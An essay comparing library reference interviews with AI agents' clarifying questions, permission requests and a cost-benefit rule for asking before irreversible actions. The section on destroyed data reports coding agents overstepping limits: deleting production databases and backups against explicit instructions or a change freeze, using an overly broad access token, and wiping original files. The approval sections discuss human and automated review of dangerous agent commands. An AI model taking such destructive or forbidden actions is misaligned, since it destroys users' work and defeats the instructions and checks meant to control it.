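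Training alone isn't enough, because people slip back into old habits. Dyson says that staff gave wrong answers mainly because they lacked skill in the recommended behaviours or couldn't apply them consistently at work, which is why the Maryland programme included coaching. Temple University tried a similar scheme in 1989, in which about half of the reference staff spent a semester watching each other at the desk and giving feedback. They told Arthur that it had made them more alert to how they questioned patrons, but the library didn't measure whether patrons got better answers. A developer can update every copy of an AI assistant at once instead of coaching each one, but a model that has learned to ask questions about coding problems may not do so when someone wants a folder tidied.

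Librarians also seldom find out that they should have asked. In a 1999 study by Radford, which Bidwell quotes, a librarian gave a student a short demonstration of a psychology database and thought it had gone all right because "I didn't have to really interact too much". The student thought the librarian didn't want to help, but had said she had what she needed, so the librarian had no reason to do anything differently next time. An AI assistant's developers may have a complete record of such a conversation and still learn nothing from it if the user says thanks and then redoes the work by hand.

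## When questions annoy the person being helped

If questions annoy people, librarians have a good reason to skip some. A study of online chat at Ontario universities found that users were more often dissatisfied when staff asked them a clarifying question. This seems to contradict the Library Visit Study.

### The Ontario chat study

*Dissatisfaction in Chat Reference Users* (Logan, Barrett and Pagotto, 2019) used records from Ask a Librarian, a chat service that Ontario university libraries run together. The service handled 9,424 chats between June and December 2016, and users completed an exit survey for 1,395 of them (15 percent). Four of the survey questions dealt with satisfaction: the quality of the service, the amount of help, chat as a way of getting help, and whether the person would use it again. The researchers selected 473 chats, made up of all 217 in which the user gave a neutral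 or dissatisfied answer to one of these questions and a random 256 in which the user was satisfied on all four.

They then coded the transcripts for 13 behaviours. A chat counted as containing clarification if staff asked at least one question, open or closed, about what the user needed. If staff restated the need and checked that they had it right, that counted separately as confirmation. Other behaviours included transferring the user to a colleague, referring them to another person or service, and telling them the library couldn't do what they wanted.

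Taken one at a time, 11 of the 13 behaviours had a statistically significant link with dissatisfaction. The exceptions were confirmation (p = 0.09) and inviting the user to come back (p = 0.73). Since several behaviours can occur in the same chat, the researchers put the 11 into a logistic regression, which estimates the link for each behaviour while holding the others fixed. Six remained significant:

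| What happened in the chat | Coefficient | Odds of dissatisfaction multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Staff transferred the user to a colleague | 1.031 | 2.8 |
| Staff asked a clarifying question | 0.679 | 2.0 |
| Staff referred the user elsewhere | 0.528 | 1.7 |
| Staff showed interest or empathy | −0.689 | 0.5 |
| Both sides agreed that the chat was over | −0.920 | 0.4 |
| Staff kept a professional tone | −1.287 | 0.3 |

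Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. If one chat in six leaves the user dissatisfied, the odds are 1 to 5. Doubling them gives 2 to 5, or two chats in seven, so the share of dissatisfied users rises from 17 to 29 percent. The coefficient for clarification, 0.679, is the natural logarithm of the odds multiplier, so the multiplier is *e* to the power 0.679, or 1.97. This estimate is imprecise, as the coefficient's standard error of 0.22 implies a range of about 1.3 to 3.0 for the multiplier.

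Telling users "no" was associated with dissatisfaction on its own, but the link was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for the other behaviours (p = 0.12). They suspect that a clear "no" bothers people less because it lets them try something else at once, such as an interlibrary loan. Transfers, referrals and clarifying questions all delay the answer.

### Whether the question is to blame

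Staff are more likely to ask a clarifying question when the user's question is hard, and hard questions are more likely to leave users dissatisfied. This alone could produce the Ontario result. Suppose a service handles 1,000 chats, half of them easy and half hard. Whether or not staff ask anything, 10 percent of users with easy questions and 30 percent of users with hard ones leave dissatisfied. Staff ask a clarifying question in 30 percent of the easy chats and 80 percent of the hard ones.

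| Type of chat | With a clarifying question | Dissatisfied | Without one | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 150 | 15 | 350 | 35 |
| Hard | 400 | 120 | 100 | 30 |
| All | 550 | 135 (25%) | 450 | 65 (14%) |

In this example, the odds of dissatisfaction are 135 to 415 with a question and 65 to 385 without one, so they are 1.9 times as high with a question. That ratio is almost the same as in Ontario, although the questions here annoyed nobody.

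Logan and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out possible confounding variables. An obvious one is the difficulty of the question. Transfers and referrals probably capture some of this, because staff tend to refer complicated questions, but are unlikely to capture all of it. The user's mood could matter too. Someone who has spent hours failing to find articles may arrive annoyed and type a request too short for staff to answer without asking a question.

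The study's coding also counts all clarifying questions the same, whether or not they lead to the right article. In one chat, a staff member asked what the user meant by "a booking", and the user explained that it was like booking a study room. The staff member, who worked at a different university, found nothing and told the user to phone the library.

Exit surveys record how people felt about the help, and a user who quickly got a wrong answer may have felt fine. *Seeking Synchronicity* (Connaway and Radford, 2011) argues that clarification makes answers more accurate. It cites 98 factual questions that librarians answered correctly, 72 with clarification and 21 without. But librarians asked clarifying questions in 74 percent of all the chats studied. If they did so at the same rate for factual questions, about 73 of any 98 would include clarification even if it made no difference to accuracy.

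The library students in Nilsen's study could still have been right to want an interview. They were assigned to judge the service, whereas the Ontario users mostly had something else to do. The two groups also made a similar complaint, that staff didn't understand what they wanted. That problem can come from asking too little, as when a student asks about ulcers and gets a book on the wrong kind, or from asking needlessly, as when someone who has already explained everything has to explain it again.

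The contradiction is also weaker than it looks, because Nilsen's figures are poor evidence that interviews made the students more satisfied. A Carnegie Mellon University study, which Logan and colleagues cite, found that chat users almost always responded positively to clarifying questions, though some may only have been polite. Logan and colleagues themselves say that staff must keep asking questions because they can't otherwise understand what the user needs.

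### What being asked costs

**Delay.** People who use chat reference care a lot about speed. Connaway, Dickey and Radford (2011), in *If It Is Too Inconvenient, I'm Not Going After It*, surveyed 137 of them in 2007 and 2008. Convenience was important in choosing chat for 95 percent, and 89 percent valued immediate answers. In telephone interviews with 76 users, most said subject expertise was very important to them, but only 42 percent were willing to wait for a specialist.

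Convenience covers more than speed, though. In the survey, 73 percent said being unable to get to the library was an important reason for using chat, and a person at home with a sick child may be in no hurry. Connaway and Radford advise staff to ask users whether they would rather get a quick answer or wait for a fuller one.

More recent evidence suggests that time alone doesn't annoy people much. *Comparison of Librarian and Patron Ratings of Synchronous Chat Interactions* (Owens and Brooks, 2025) examined 710 chats at two American universities. Users' ratings had almost no correlation with the wait for a first reply, the length of the chat or the number of messages (coefficients between −0.04 and 0.06). The study had little room to detect an effect, since 86 percent of users gave the top rating and the average wait was only 20 seconds. Still, if extra questions irritated people by taking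 up time, longer chats should have had somewhat lower ratings, unless the additional help made up for it.

Logan and colleagues think the Ontario users wanted staff to understand them without a long explanation. A complicated need is hard to explain in a chat window. Offering a choice of answers reduces typing but may leave out the right one.

One dissatisfied Ontario user had given "enough info" and still felt that the librarian "didn't really understand what I wanted". Asking about something the person has already said suggests that nobody was listening. An agent can search the whole conversation before it asks, so such a question is harder to excuse from an agent than from a librarian with three chats open.

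**Feeling judged.** RUSA's guidelines tell staff to find out which searches a person has already tried, but the question can put people off if it is badly worded. Connaway and Radford report that "Have you already checked the online catalog?" often made users log off abruptly, perhaps because they were ashamed of not having done something obvious. They recommend "Have you had a chance to get started?" instead. Rather than "Is this a homework assignment?", they prefer an open question about what the person will do with the information. They don't say how many users logged off, so the size of the effect is unknown, but the advice is easy to follow. An AI agent could similarly ask "What does the error message say?" rather than "Did you read the error message?"

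A question can annoy people who don't know the answer. The library technician learned nothing by asking what "Dart's Child" was, because the patron didn't know. A question like this takes time and can make the person feel stupid. Students who are new to research may have the same trouble with questions about the type of source they need.

Owens and Brooks describe a chat in which this may have happened. A student wanted "academically acceptable" sources on a topic. The librarian asked what the student needed and whether the assignment set any limits, explained the library's search tool, and linked to a sample search. The researchers gave the chat 10 out of 12, but the student stopped replying and rated it 2 out of 4. Owens and Brooks suggest that the student felt overwhelmed, or had wanted a list of sources rather than a lesson in searching.

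In another chat, a user asked for a good book on educating young people about protesting. Without a greeting or any questions, the staff member replied only that the main search engine might have some articles and that there were probably no recent books. The researchers gave this 4 points, the lowest possible score, but the user gave it the highest rating. The user may have been an experienced searcher who needed only a pointer. Or a question might have led to a much better book, and the user had no way of knowing that.

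Librarians and users judged the chats by different standards. Under the researchers' scoring guide, which rewards staff for asking questions, 56 percent of the chats reached the top band, compared with 86 percent under the users' ratings. Users gave only 11 chats the lowest rating. In three of these, staff never replied or left and didn't come back, and in five the user felt the question had not been fully answered. The researchers don't attribute any of these 11 ratings to too much questioning.

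### How AI users react to clarifying questions

A few well-chosen questions seem to please AI users more than they annoy them. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an AI assistant for three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. For half the participants, chosen at random, the assistant asked two questions before each answer. These participants were more satisfied with the assistant than the other half were (5.3 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and felt it better understood what mattered to them. Only 17 percent of them agreed that answering the questions took extra effort.

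The experiment made the questions as painless as possible. Participants only had to choose between two options, and the researchers had selected the best of three candidate questions on each topic. The assistant's answers followed these choices, while the other group got answers based on randomly picked preferences. That group may have been less satisfied because the answers suited them less well.

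The experiment also revealed a problem that participants didn't notice. Each person received one sound answer and two that broke a requirement they had in writing. For the smart lock, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it themselves, then recommend an otherwise suitable lock that took two weeks to arrive, although the instructions required installation within one week.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
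|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Sound answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

After being asked questions, people were more willing to accept any answer. Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for sound answers and 13 for faulty ones, so the questions didn't help people tell the two apart. People who had answered questions accepted 60 percent of faulty answers when the mistake concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43 percent when it didn't.

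Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations, which their experiment can't separate. People may treat a topic as settled once they have discussed it, or an answer that reflects their own choice may look as though the assistant has thought it through. Nobody in the experiment had to use the wrong lock, so people might check more carefully when the decision is real. Still, an assistant that has asked about installation should itself check the delivery date, and the researchers recommend extra automatic checks of this kind.

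User ratings can therefore mislead a developer in both directions. A developer who relied on the Ontario results could discourage questions that would have led to better answers, and in this experiment higher ratings were associated with more undetected mistakes.

### Requests for approval

Agents also ask permission to take actions, such as running a command or changing a file. Unlike a clarifying question, an approval request comes when the agent already has a plan, and it lets the user check the next step. It may be the only thing that stops a misunderstanding from leading to a deleted file, so it matters whether people read it.

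In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97 percent of permission requests from Claude Code, its coding agent, according to the company's own usage figures in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure doesn't prove inattention, because most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands that a careful reader would also approve.

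In a more telling test by Anthropic, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 14 percent, according to a summary by the software vendor Hyrax. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The decline fits approval fatigue, though testers may also have relaxed because nothing had gone wrong. But even early in a session they let through about five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue can explain only part of the failure.

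Some of the rest may come from requests that people can't understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions, so the user can't tell what it will do to their files without opening it. Asking for approval in this case is much like asking a patron a question they can't answer, except that the user can still press "allow" without understanding the request.

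In a study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people who used agents said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away. The researchers recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, so these proportions may not hold for other users. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of five commercial agents, warns that relying on users to approve actions makes those users more likely to ignore warnings or grant too much access.

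In Anthropic's test, an automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline over a session. Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it was justifying a new default under which users are asked less often. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests won't keep people safe, but points out that the reviewer missed 11 percent. The reviewer also can't supply the user's reason for wanting the disk cleared if the user has never given one.

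Users who turn off approval requests may still be supervising the agent. CFA UK, a society of investment professionals, reposted an Anthropic study's finding that new Claude Code users let the agent act without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5 to about 9 percent, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. They may find it a better use of their attention to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong.

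Growing trust could explain part of this change, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or a need to get on with their work. A developer who treats every click on "allow" as evidence of trust could give the agent more freedom than its users want.

People pay more attention when an agent shows them a whole plan than when it asks permission for each action. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully and approve individual actions by reflex. Plans may also be wrong more often than single commands, but users could hardly reject so many without reading some of them. A plan is easier to judge, too, because it describes the work in terms of what the user asked for.

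Users who are used to approving an agent's requests without reading them may treat its clarifying questions the same way if the two look alike. Suppose an agent has asked for permission 50 times while tidying a server, and then displays "Delete the old backups?" in the same kind of box. The user may well press "allow" without reading it. If the agent asked "Which of these backups do you still need?" instead, the user would at least have to look at the list to answer.

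## How irreversible consequences change the decision to ask

If an agent asks "Which of these backups do you still need?", the user might spend two minutes checking the list. Whether that time is well spent depends on how likely the agent was to delete the wrong backups and how much the user would have lost. Decision theorists call the benefit of asking the value of information, which is how much the expected result improves if someone learns a fact before deciding. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966, and treats an agent's decision to interrupt its user as a special case.

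### A rule for when to ask

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a procedure for AI agents. The agent estimates how likely the user is to want each of several things, then calculates the expected value of the best action it could take now. For each question it could ask, it predicts the possible replies and how each would change its estimates. It then calculates the value of the best action after each reply and averages these values, weighted by how likely each reply is. The value of the question is this average minus the value of acting now.

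The agent asks the most valuable question if its value outweighs the burden on the user, and repeats the process after the reply. When no question meets that test, the agent acts. The researchers allowed only closed questions to keep the calculation manageable, so the agent can't evaluate an interpretation of the request that it hasn't already considered.

A simpler rule covers the common case in which the agent has one leading reading of the request and one question in mind. It needs four numbers:

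- *p*, the chance that the leading reading is wrong,
- *L*, the loss from acting on that reading if it is wrong,
- *a*, the chance that the reply settles the matter,
- *c*, the cost of asking, including any annoyance as well as the user's time.

If the agent acts at once, its expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, it always pays *c*. With probability *a*, the reply settles the matter and the agent avoids the loss. Otherwise it knows no more than before, acts on its leading reading, and still faces an expected loss of *p* × *L*. The total for asking is therefore *c* + (1 − *a*) × *p* × *L*, which is less than *p* × *L* when

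*a* × *p* × *L* > *c*.

Dividing both sides by *a* × *L* gives the threshold *p* = *c* / (*a* × *L*), and asking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above it. An agent acts prematurely if it acts on one reading when a worthwhile question could have shown that reading to be wrong.

The rule leaves out the agent's option to decline to act after an unhelpful reply, which would make asking more valuable. It also leaves out that a reply can mislead, as when a student confirms that he wants *Oranges and Peaches*, and that a question can lose value if the agent delays it until much of the work is done.

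### Three cases

The numbers in these cases are illustrative. Everything lost or spent is measured in minutes of the user's time, and *a* is always 0.8, meaning four out of five replies resolve the uncertainty.

In the first case, a patron asks for a book, and the librarian thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the patron wants a different one with a similar title. Fetching the wrong book from the basement would waste 10 minutes. Asking saves an expected 0.8 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.6 minutes and takes only half a minute, so the librarian should ask.

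In the second case, a user tells an agent to delete last year's survey responses. The agent is 98 percent sure that "last year" means the last calendar year, but the office might count in academic years. Nobody could recover the files, and collecting the responses again would take 2,000 minutes, or about four working days. Asking takes two minutes of the user's time and saves an expected 0.8 × 0.02 × 2,000 = 32 minutes, so the agent should ask even though it is very probably right.

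The third case has the same instruction and the same doubt, but the user could restore the files from a backup in 10 minutes. Asking now saves an expected 0.8 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.16 minutes, or about 10 seconds, and still takes two minutes, so the agent should delete the files without asking. If there is no backup yet, it should make one first.

| Case | Minutes saved by asking | Minutes spent asking | What to do | Ask if *p* is above |
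|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong book | 1.6 | 0.5 | Ask | 6.25% |
| Permanent deletion | 32 | 2 | Ask | 0.125% (1 in 800) |
| Deletion with a backup | 0.16 | 2 | Don't ask | 25% |

The permanent deletion is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo its effects, or that undoing them would be about as bad as the original loss. An error is a tenth as likely as it was with the book, and the question takes four times as long, but the case for asking is much stronger because the loss is 200 times as large.

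Some agents ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level. No single level can get both deletions right, because the agent is 98 percent confident about each. It would ask about both if the level were 99 percent, and about neither if it were 95 percent.

Dong and colleagues tested their procedure on a guessing game with low and high stakes. The agent asked questions to identify one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1, or one of 15 possible diseases in a patient, for a reward of 10. In one comparison, where each question carried the same penalty in both versions, their agent kept asking about the disease for several rounds after an agent that used a fixed confidence threshold had stopped.

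The procedure did well overall, but not when the penalty for asking was high. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 when the penalty was 0.05 per question, and the best alternative scored 3.65. At a penalty of 0.10, it scored 1.38, and an agent with a well-chosen confidence level scored 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored zero, so the procedure must have overvalued some of its questions.

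### Making an action reversible

When the deletion is permanent, acting at once loses an expected 40 minutes. Asking first reduces this to 10 minutes, two for the question and eight for the times when the reply doesn't help. If the agent makes a backup and then deletes the files, the expected loss is only 0.2 minutes plus any time the user spends on the backup. The backup is better than the question as long as it takes less than 9.8 minutes of the user's time, and an agent can usually copy a folder without taking any. A backup also protects against mistakes that a question about the user's meaning wouldn't catch, such as a slip in the delete command.

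But backups sometimes fail. A copy may be incomplete, or nobody may notice the mistake before the backup is deleted. If the agent deletes the wrong responses in June and keeps the backup for 30 days, a user who next opens the files in December will have lost both the responses and the backup. If the failure rate in this example is more than about 6 percent, the agent should ask as well as make the backup.

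An agent can also make an action reversible by moving files to a trash folder instead of erasing them, saving an email as a draft, or trying out a change on a copy of a database. But it can't make people forget a confidential email they have already read, and it may not be able to get back a payment to a stranger. Sometimes the user needs the action to be irreversible. If a customer has demanded that a company erase their personal data, an agent that quietly keeps a copy hasn't done what the company asked.

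### Data that agents have destroyed

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. When he returned, Claude had deleted his autumn syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026). He recovered the files from Dropbox's version history. It isn't known whether Claude misread the request, used a faulty tool or had more access than Baude intended. But no ordinary reading of "renumber the pages" includes deleting a syllabus, so a question about the page numbers would probably not have helped.

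SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* describes how, in April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, in under 10 seconds. The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, had a problem with login credentials in the staging environment, where the company tests its software. It used an access token with very broad permissions to send a single delete command to Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that restoring the business took 30 hours and that Railway's chief executive helped recover data.

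The PocketOS backups didn't protect against this mistake because the same command could delete them. Dropbox's version history survived because Claude couldn't reach it, and Cross recommends keeping recovery copies where the agent can't touch them. Railway has since added more ways to undo or contain an agent's work. Its *Changelog #0308* (2026) announces isolated virtual computers for agents, with checkpoints that save the state of the files, and early access to a feature that restores a MySQL database to an earlier state.

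Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the PocketOS agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. Nobody had asked for the deletion, so an agent following those instructions would have left the database alone or asked first. Another instruction to ask before deleting might not have helped, because the agent could have disregarded that too. The agent later admitted breaking the rules, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence of what caused it.

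In a similar case in July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin said that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had declared a freeze on changes (Fortune, 2025).

An agent can also understand an instruction but fail to follow it because it gets a fact wrong. Cross describes an unverified account from September 2026 in which a developer told Claude Code "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original". The agent reportedly deleted about 48,000 of the original files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to folders stored elsewhere. An agent can therefore delete the originals while working in what appears to be the copy. The developer had already said which files to protect, and the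 agent could have checked for itself where the folders led.

In the PocketOS, Replit and September cases, *a* was close to zero because the user's wishes were already clear, so the reply to a clarifying question would have settled nothing. It is high when an agent guesses at an unclear instruction, like the one to "handle" some requests in the example from She and colleagues. If the agent had asked whether to pay the overdue tickets, the reply would have prevented the mistake.

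She and colleagues build this distinction into their checking program. It first checks whether the agent has chosen a suitable tool, then whether details such as the recipient and the amount come from the user's request or from earlier results. Last, it checks whether the request could reasonably mean something else, which is the failure a clarifying question can fix. On one set of tests, the program made errors on 2.1 percent of the runs that contained a mistaken action, compared with 44.3 percent for an AI judge that didn't use these steps. On a second set, the figures were 18.7 and 32.4 percent.

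A request for approval might have helped where a clarifying question would not have. If Claude Code had displayed "This will delete 48,000 files", the number alone might have alarmed the developer, provided they read it.

None of these incidents clearly involves an agent guessing at an unclear instruction. This may be because such guesses seldom destroy much data. But people also have more reason to publicise a disaster when they can show that their instructions were clear, so well-known incidents are a poor guide to how often a question would have helped.

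### Interviews before paid searches

Librarians seldom destroy anything while helping a patron, but some of their searches have cost money. In the 1970s, a librarian typically searched a remote database on the patron's behalf, and the company that ran the system charged for connection time and for printing the results. If the search missed what the patron needed, the library couldn't get the money back.

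Cogswell's *On-Line Search Services* described online searching at the University of Pennsylvania in 1978. A typical request took almost an hour of a librarian's time, including 30 to 40 minutes for the interview beforehand and only about 15 for the search itself. In the year to June 1977, the vendors charged $7,800 for 420 searches, or about $18.60 each, and patrons paid $6,500 of this. A librarian's time cost $6.75 an hour.

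At a real service, a wasted search cost about $20, counting the vendor's charge and 15 minutes of the librarian's time, and a 35-minute interview cost about $4. Under the rule, an interview of that length, if done only to prevent wasted searches, had to prevent one about 19 percent of the time to pay for itself. A five-minute interview cost 56 cents and had to prevent one less than 3 percent of the time. Both percentages would be higher if they included the value of the patron's time.

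But librarians at Pennsylvania also used the long interviews to explain what each database contained, how to search it and what it couldn't do. Cogswell reports that patrons described their needs much better on later visits. Patrons also seemed to accept the fees. Of the 156 who returned a questionnaire sent with their bill, 87 percent thought the cost was reasonable, but another 255 didn't return it.

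In White's 1998 analysis of 610 questions asked before searches of this kind, both librarians and clients asked mainly about the subject and the service the client wanted. Clients also asked how the librarian would search and what the results would look like. About half of the questions were verification questions, which ask whether something is so (for example, "Do you want only articles in English?"). About 22 percent were requests or asked for a judgement.

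It makes sense to check the subject and the service before paying for a search, because a short question can save the cost of a wasted search. But White's figures don't compare interviews before paid searches with interviews before free ones, so we can't tell from them whether the expense made librarians check more carefully.

White found that librarians dominated the interview before the search. But in Wu's 1992 study of 38 sessions, as described by Spink, Goodrum and Robins, patrons asked librarians more questions during the online search than librarians asked them. The librarians may have already learned most of what they needed to know, or the patrons may have been reacting to the results.

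There is little evidence on whether better preparation saved money. Fitzgerald (1981), in *The Value of The Search Request Form in The Negotiation Process*, studied 87 searches at a health sciences library in Illinois. In 46, patrons wrote their request on a form before talking to the librarian, and in the other 41 they talked first. Fitzgerald expected the first group to do better, partly because they would ask for what they wanted and not for what they thought the system could supply, which was Taylor's concern too. The first group did do better on six of the nine measures, including cost and time online, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Both groups spoke to a librarian, so the study can't show what would have happened without an interview.

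Lawton and Auster also used ideas from the economics of information to predict that clients would be most satisfied when they learned a lot and the information was important to them. Clients who learned more were indeed more satisfied (19.4 against 16.3), but the importance of the information made no significant difference. If anything, clients who considered it important were slightly less satisfied. They analysed importance separately from the type of question, so their results don't show whether good questions helped more when more was at stake for the client.

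### From librarians to agents

The argument for applying library research to agents has four premises:

1. People state their needs imperfectly to any helper.
2. Helpers overrate how well they have understood.
3. Questions can repair the misunderstanding.
4. An agent's errors can cost more than a librarian's.

If all four are true, agents should often ask before they act, especially when the action is irreversible. There is a reasonable objection to each.

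People state their needs imperfectly. Nordlie's catalogue logs suggest that they also do this when using machines, and Cole's 1941 figures suggest that the problem is much more common in some libraries than in others.

The objection is that an imperfect request matters less to an agent because it can inspect the user's files. A librarian who hears "last year's survey" can't search the patron's office for a calendar, but an agent may find one in the same folder as the survey and learn that the office counts in academic years. Looking first reduces *p* and requires nothing of the user except perhaps a short wait. But files often don't record why the user wants something done, and an agent may fail to check them. In the September case, the developer's own computer contained the information about where the folders led.

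**Helpers overrate their understanding.** The librarian who demonstrated the psychology database thought they understood the request better than they did, and AI models can be overconfident too. Li and colleagues note that models often commit to one interpretation of an unclear request without acknowledging others. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which ten models asked too few clarifying questions, a problem that got worse as conversations went on.

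An overconfident agent, though, will estimate *p* badly, and the rule will give the wrong answer. Dong and colleagues compared models' stated probabilities with how often the models were right. The two matched reasonably well for animals but less well for diseases, where a mistake had worse consequences.

How much this matters depends on how far the estimate is from the threshold. In the permanent deletion, asking would still be worthwhile even if the agent's estimate of 2 percent were nearly 16 times too high. An estimate that is too low is more dangerous. An agent that put *p* at 0.1 percent would delete the files without asking, and its developers would find that number hard to check. They would need about 2,400 similar deletions without a single misreading to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 800. When the loss would be large and permanent, an agent's high confidence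 is therefore a poor reason not to ask, and a precise instruction that names the files is a much better one.

The library evidence that questions can repair the misunderstanding is mixed, and more recent research on agents suggests that the benefit depends on the quality of the questions. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, gave an agent deliberately vague requests from shoppers and airline customers. A second, smaller model decided during the task whether to ask the user a question.

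| Who asked the questions | Tasks completed | Average questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15.4% | 0 |
| The smaller model, untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| The smaller model, trained to ask informative questions | 17.8% | 1.3 |

The untrained model's questions didn't help, so *a* can be very low even when the request is unclear. The trained model's improvement was small, and the test included only 165 different tasks. Deng and colleagues report an average gain of 3.7 percent across five agents.

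One objection to this premise is that users can often correct a misunderstanding without being asked anything. If an assistant summarises the wrong report, the user can name the right one, which may take no longer than answering a question. The rule accounts for this, because *L* is then only the time it takes to notice the mistake and try again. But users can't correct a mistake they don't notice, and rephrasing an instruction won't bring back deleted files.

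An agent's errors can do more damage, as in the PocketOS deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes another case, in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased months of work.

Most library errors, by contrast, were harmless. The student who asked about jet lag and got books about light aircraft could return them. Library studies therefore provide almost no direct evidence that asking prevents serious losses. Their estimates of *p* also may not apply to irreversible actions, because people may choose their words more carefully when they tell an agent to delete something than when they ask for a book.

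This is a serious gap in the argument, but it matters less as the potential loss grows. In the wrong-book case, asking is worthwhile only if at least 25 percent of replies settle the matter, compared with 5 percent in the permanent-deletion case. An agent can therefore have good reason to ask before a permanent deletion even if the library findings apply only weakly.

Even 5 percent isn't guaranteed if agents ask too often. In Anthropic's test, people blocked only about 5 percent of dangerous commands after seeing 50 or more permission requests. If users paid as little attention to a question about the survey responses, asking would take two minutes and save an expected two minutes.

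## Asking before, during or after the work

A librarian can start searching before settling every question. Taylor found that special librarians sometimes broke off the interview to search briefly and see how much material there was on the subject. Then they went back to the patron and asked "Is this what you mean?" or "Is this in the ball park?" The reply narrowed the subject, and the librarian might repeat the process several times before feeling sure of what the patron wanted.

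Patrons sometimes bring sample references themselves. One engineer had three on a subject and asked in passing whether there were more. A request like this could grow into a major project, in which the librarians explained their search strategy to the engineer and asked him to send them any relevant papers he came across in his ordinary work.

### Showing a first result

People can often recognise what they want, or don't want, even when they can't describe it. A patron interested in Roman cooking may be unable to say how scholarly the book should be, but can tell that one full of Latin footnotes is wrong. *Beyond expert users* (2026) goes further and argues that agents should help users construct preferences as well as ask about them. Someone who has never thought about sweater necklines can't say which one they prefer, and may form a preference only by looking at some sweaters.

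A trial result can also expose a problem that neither side thought to ask about. Suppose a user tells an agent to add the date to the start of 3,000 photo names. If the agent asks which date format to use, the user might say day, month, year, because that is how they write dates. If the agent instead shows ten of the new names in the order the computer would list them, the user will see that 01-12-2018 comes before 02-03-2015 and realise that the year has to come first to keep the photos in date order.

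The ten names are a preview. An agent can also do a dry run, which lists what a command would do without running it, or write a draft for the user to read before it is sent. Any of these can replace Taylor's trial search if it is easy to produce, changes nothing that matters, and shows the part that is in doubt. Ten sample names would reveal a bad date format, but not that the agent was about to rename photos in a second folder as well, which a dry run listing 11,000 files would show.

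Some users ask to see a draft before the agent acts. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play 44 people who each gave web tasks to agents in their own words. One, an older person hiring a freelancer, wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent an offer. The agent stopped before sending it, and the simulated user rated the result 5 out of 5, but the test's automatic checker recorded a failure because the agent hadn't sent the offer. Stops that the user had requested made up 11.2 percent of the cases in which an agent scored lower than it had with the task's original wording. Training an agent on these scores would teach it to ignore such requests.

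Whether a draft is better than a question depends on how well the user can spot the draft's mistakes. Suppose an agent is writing a summary of customer complaints, there is a 30 percent chance that it has misread the request, and the user would lose 30 minutes if it has. These figures are invented, except for the 57 percent in the last row, which comes from an experiment.

| What the agent does | Minutes the user spends | Expected minutes lost to a misreading | Total |
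|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the summary on its best guess | 0 | 0.30 × 30 = 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Asks a question that settles the matter 60% of the time | 1 | 0.40 × 9 = 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Shows a short draft that settles it 90% of the time | 2 | 0.10 × 9 = 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Shows a short draft that settles it 57% of the time | 2 | 0.43 × 9 = 3.9 | 5.9 |

The draft is the better choice only if it settles the matter more than about 71 percent of the time. The last row comes from an experiment in *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents that make plans for people, such as schedules for drivers or nurses. In 79 sessions with 19 participants, 43 percent of people's replies to an incorrect plan left out the fact that would have corrected it. Simulated users left it out 7 percent of the time. Tests with simulated users may therefore greatly overstate how easy it is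 to learn from a wrong result.

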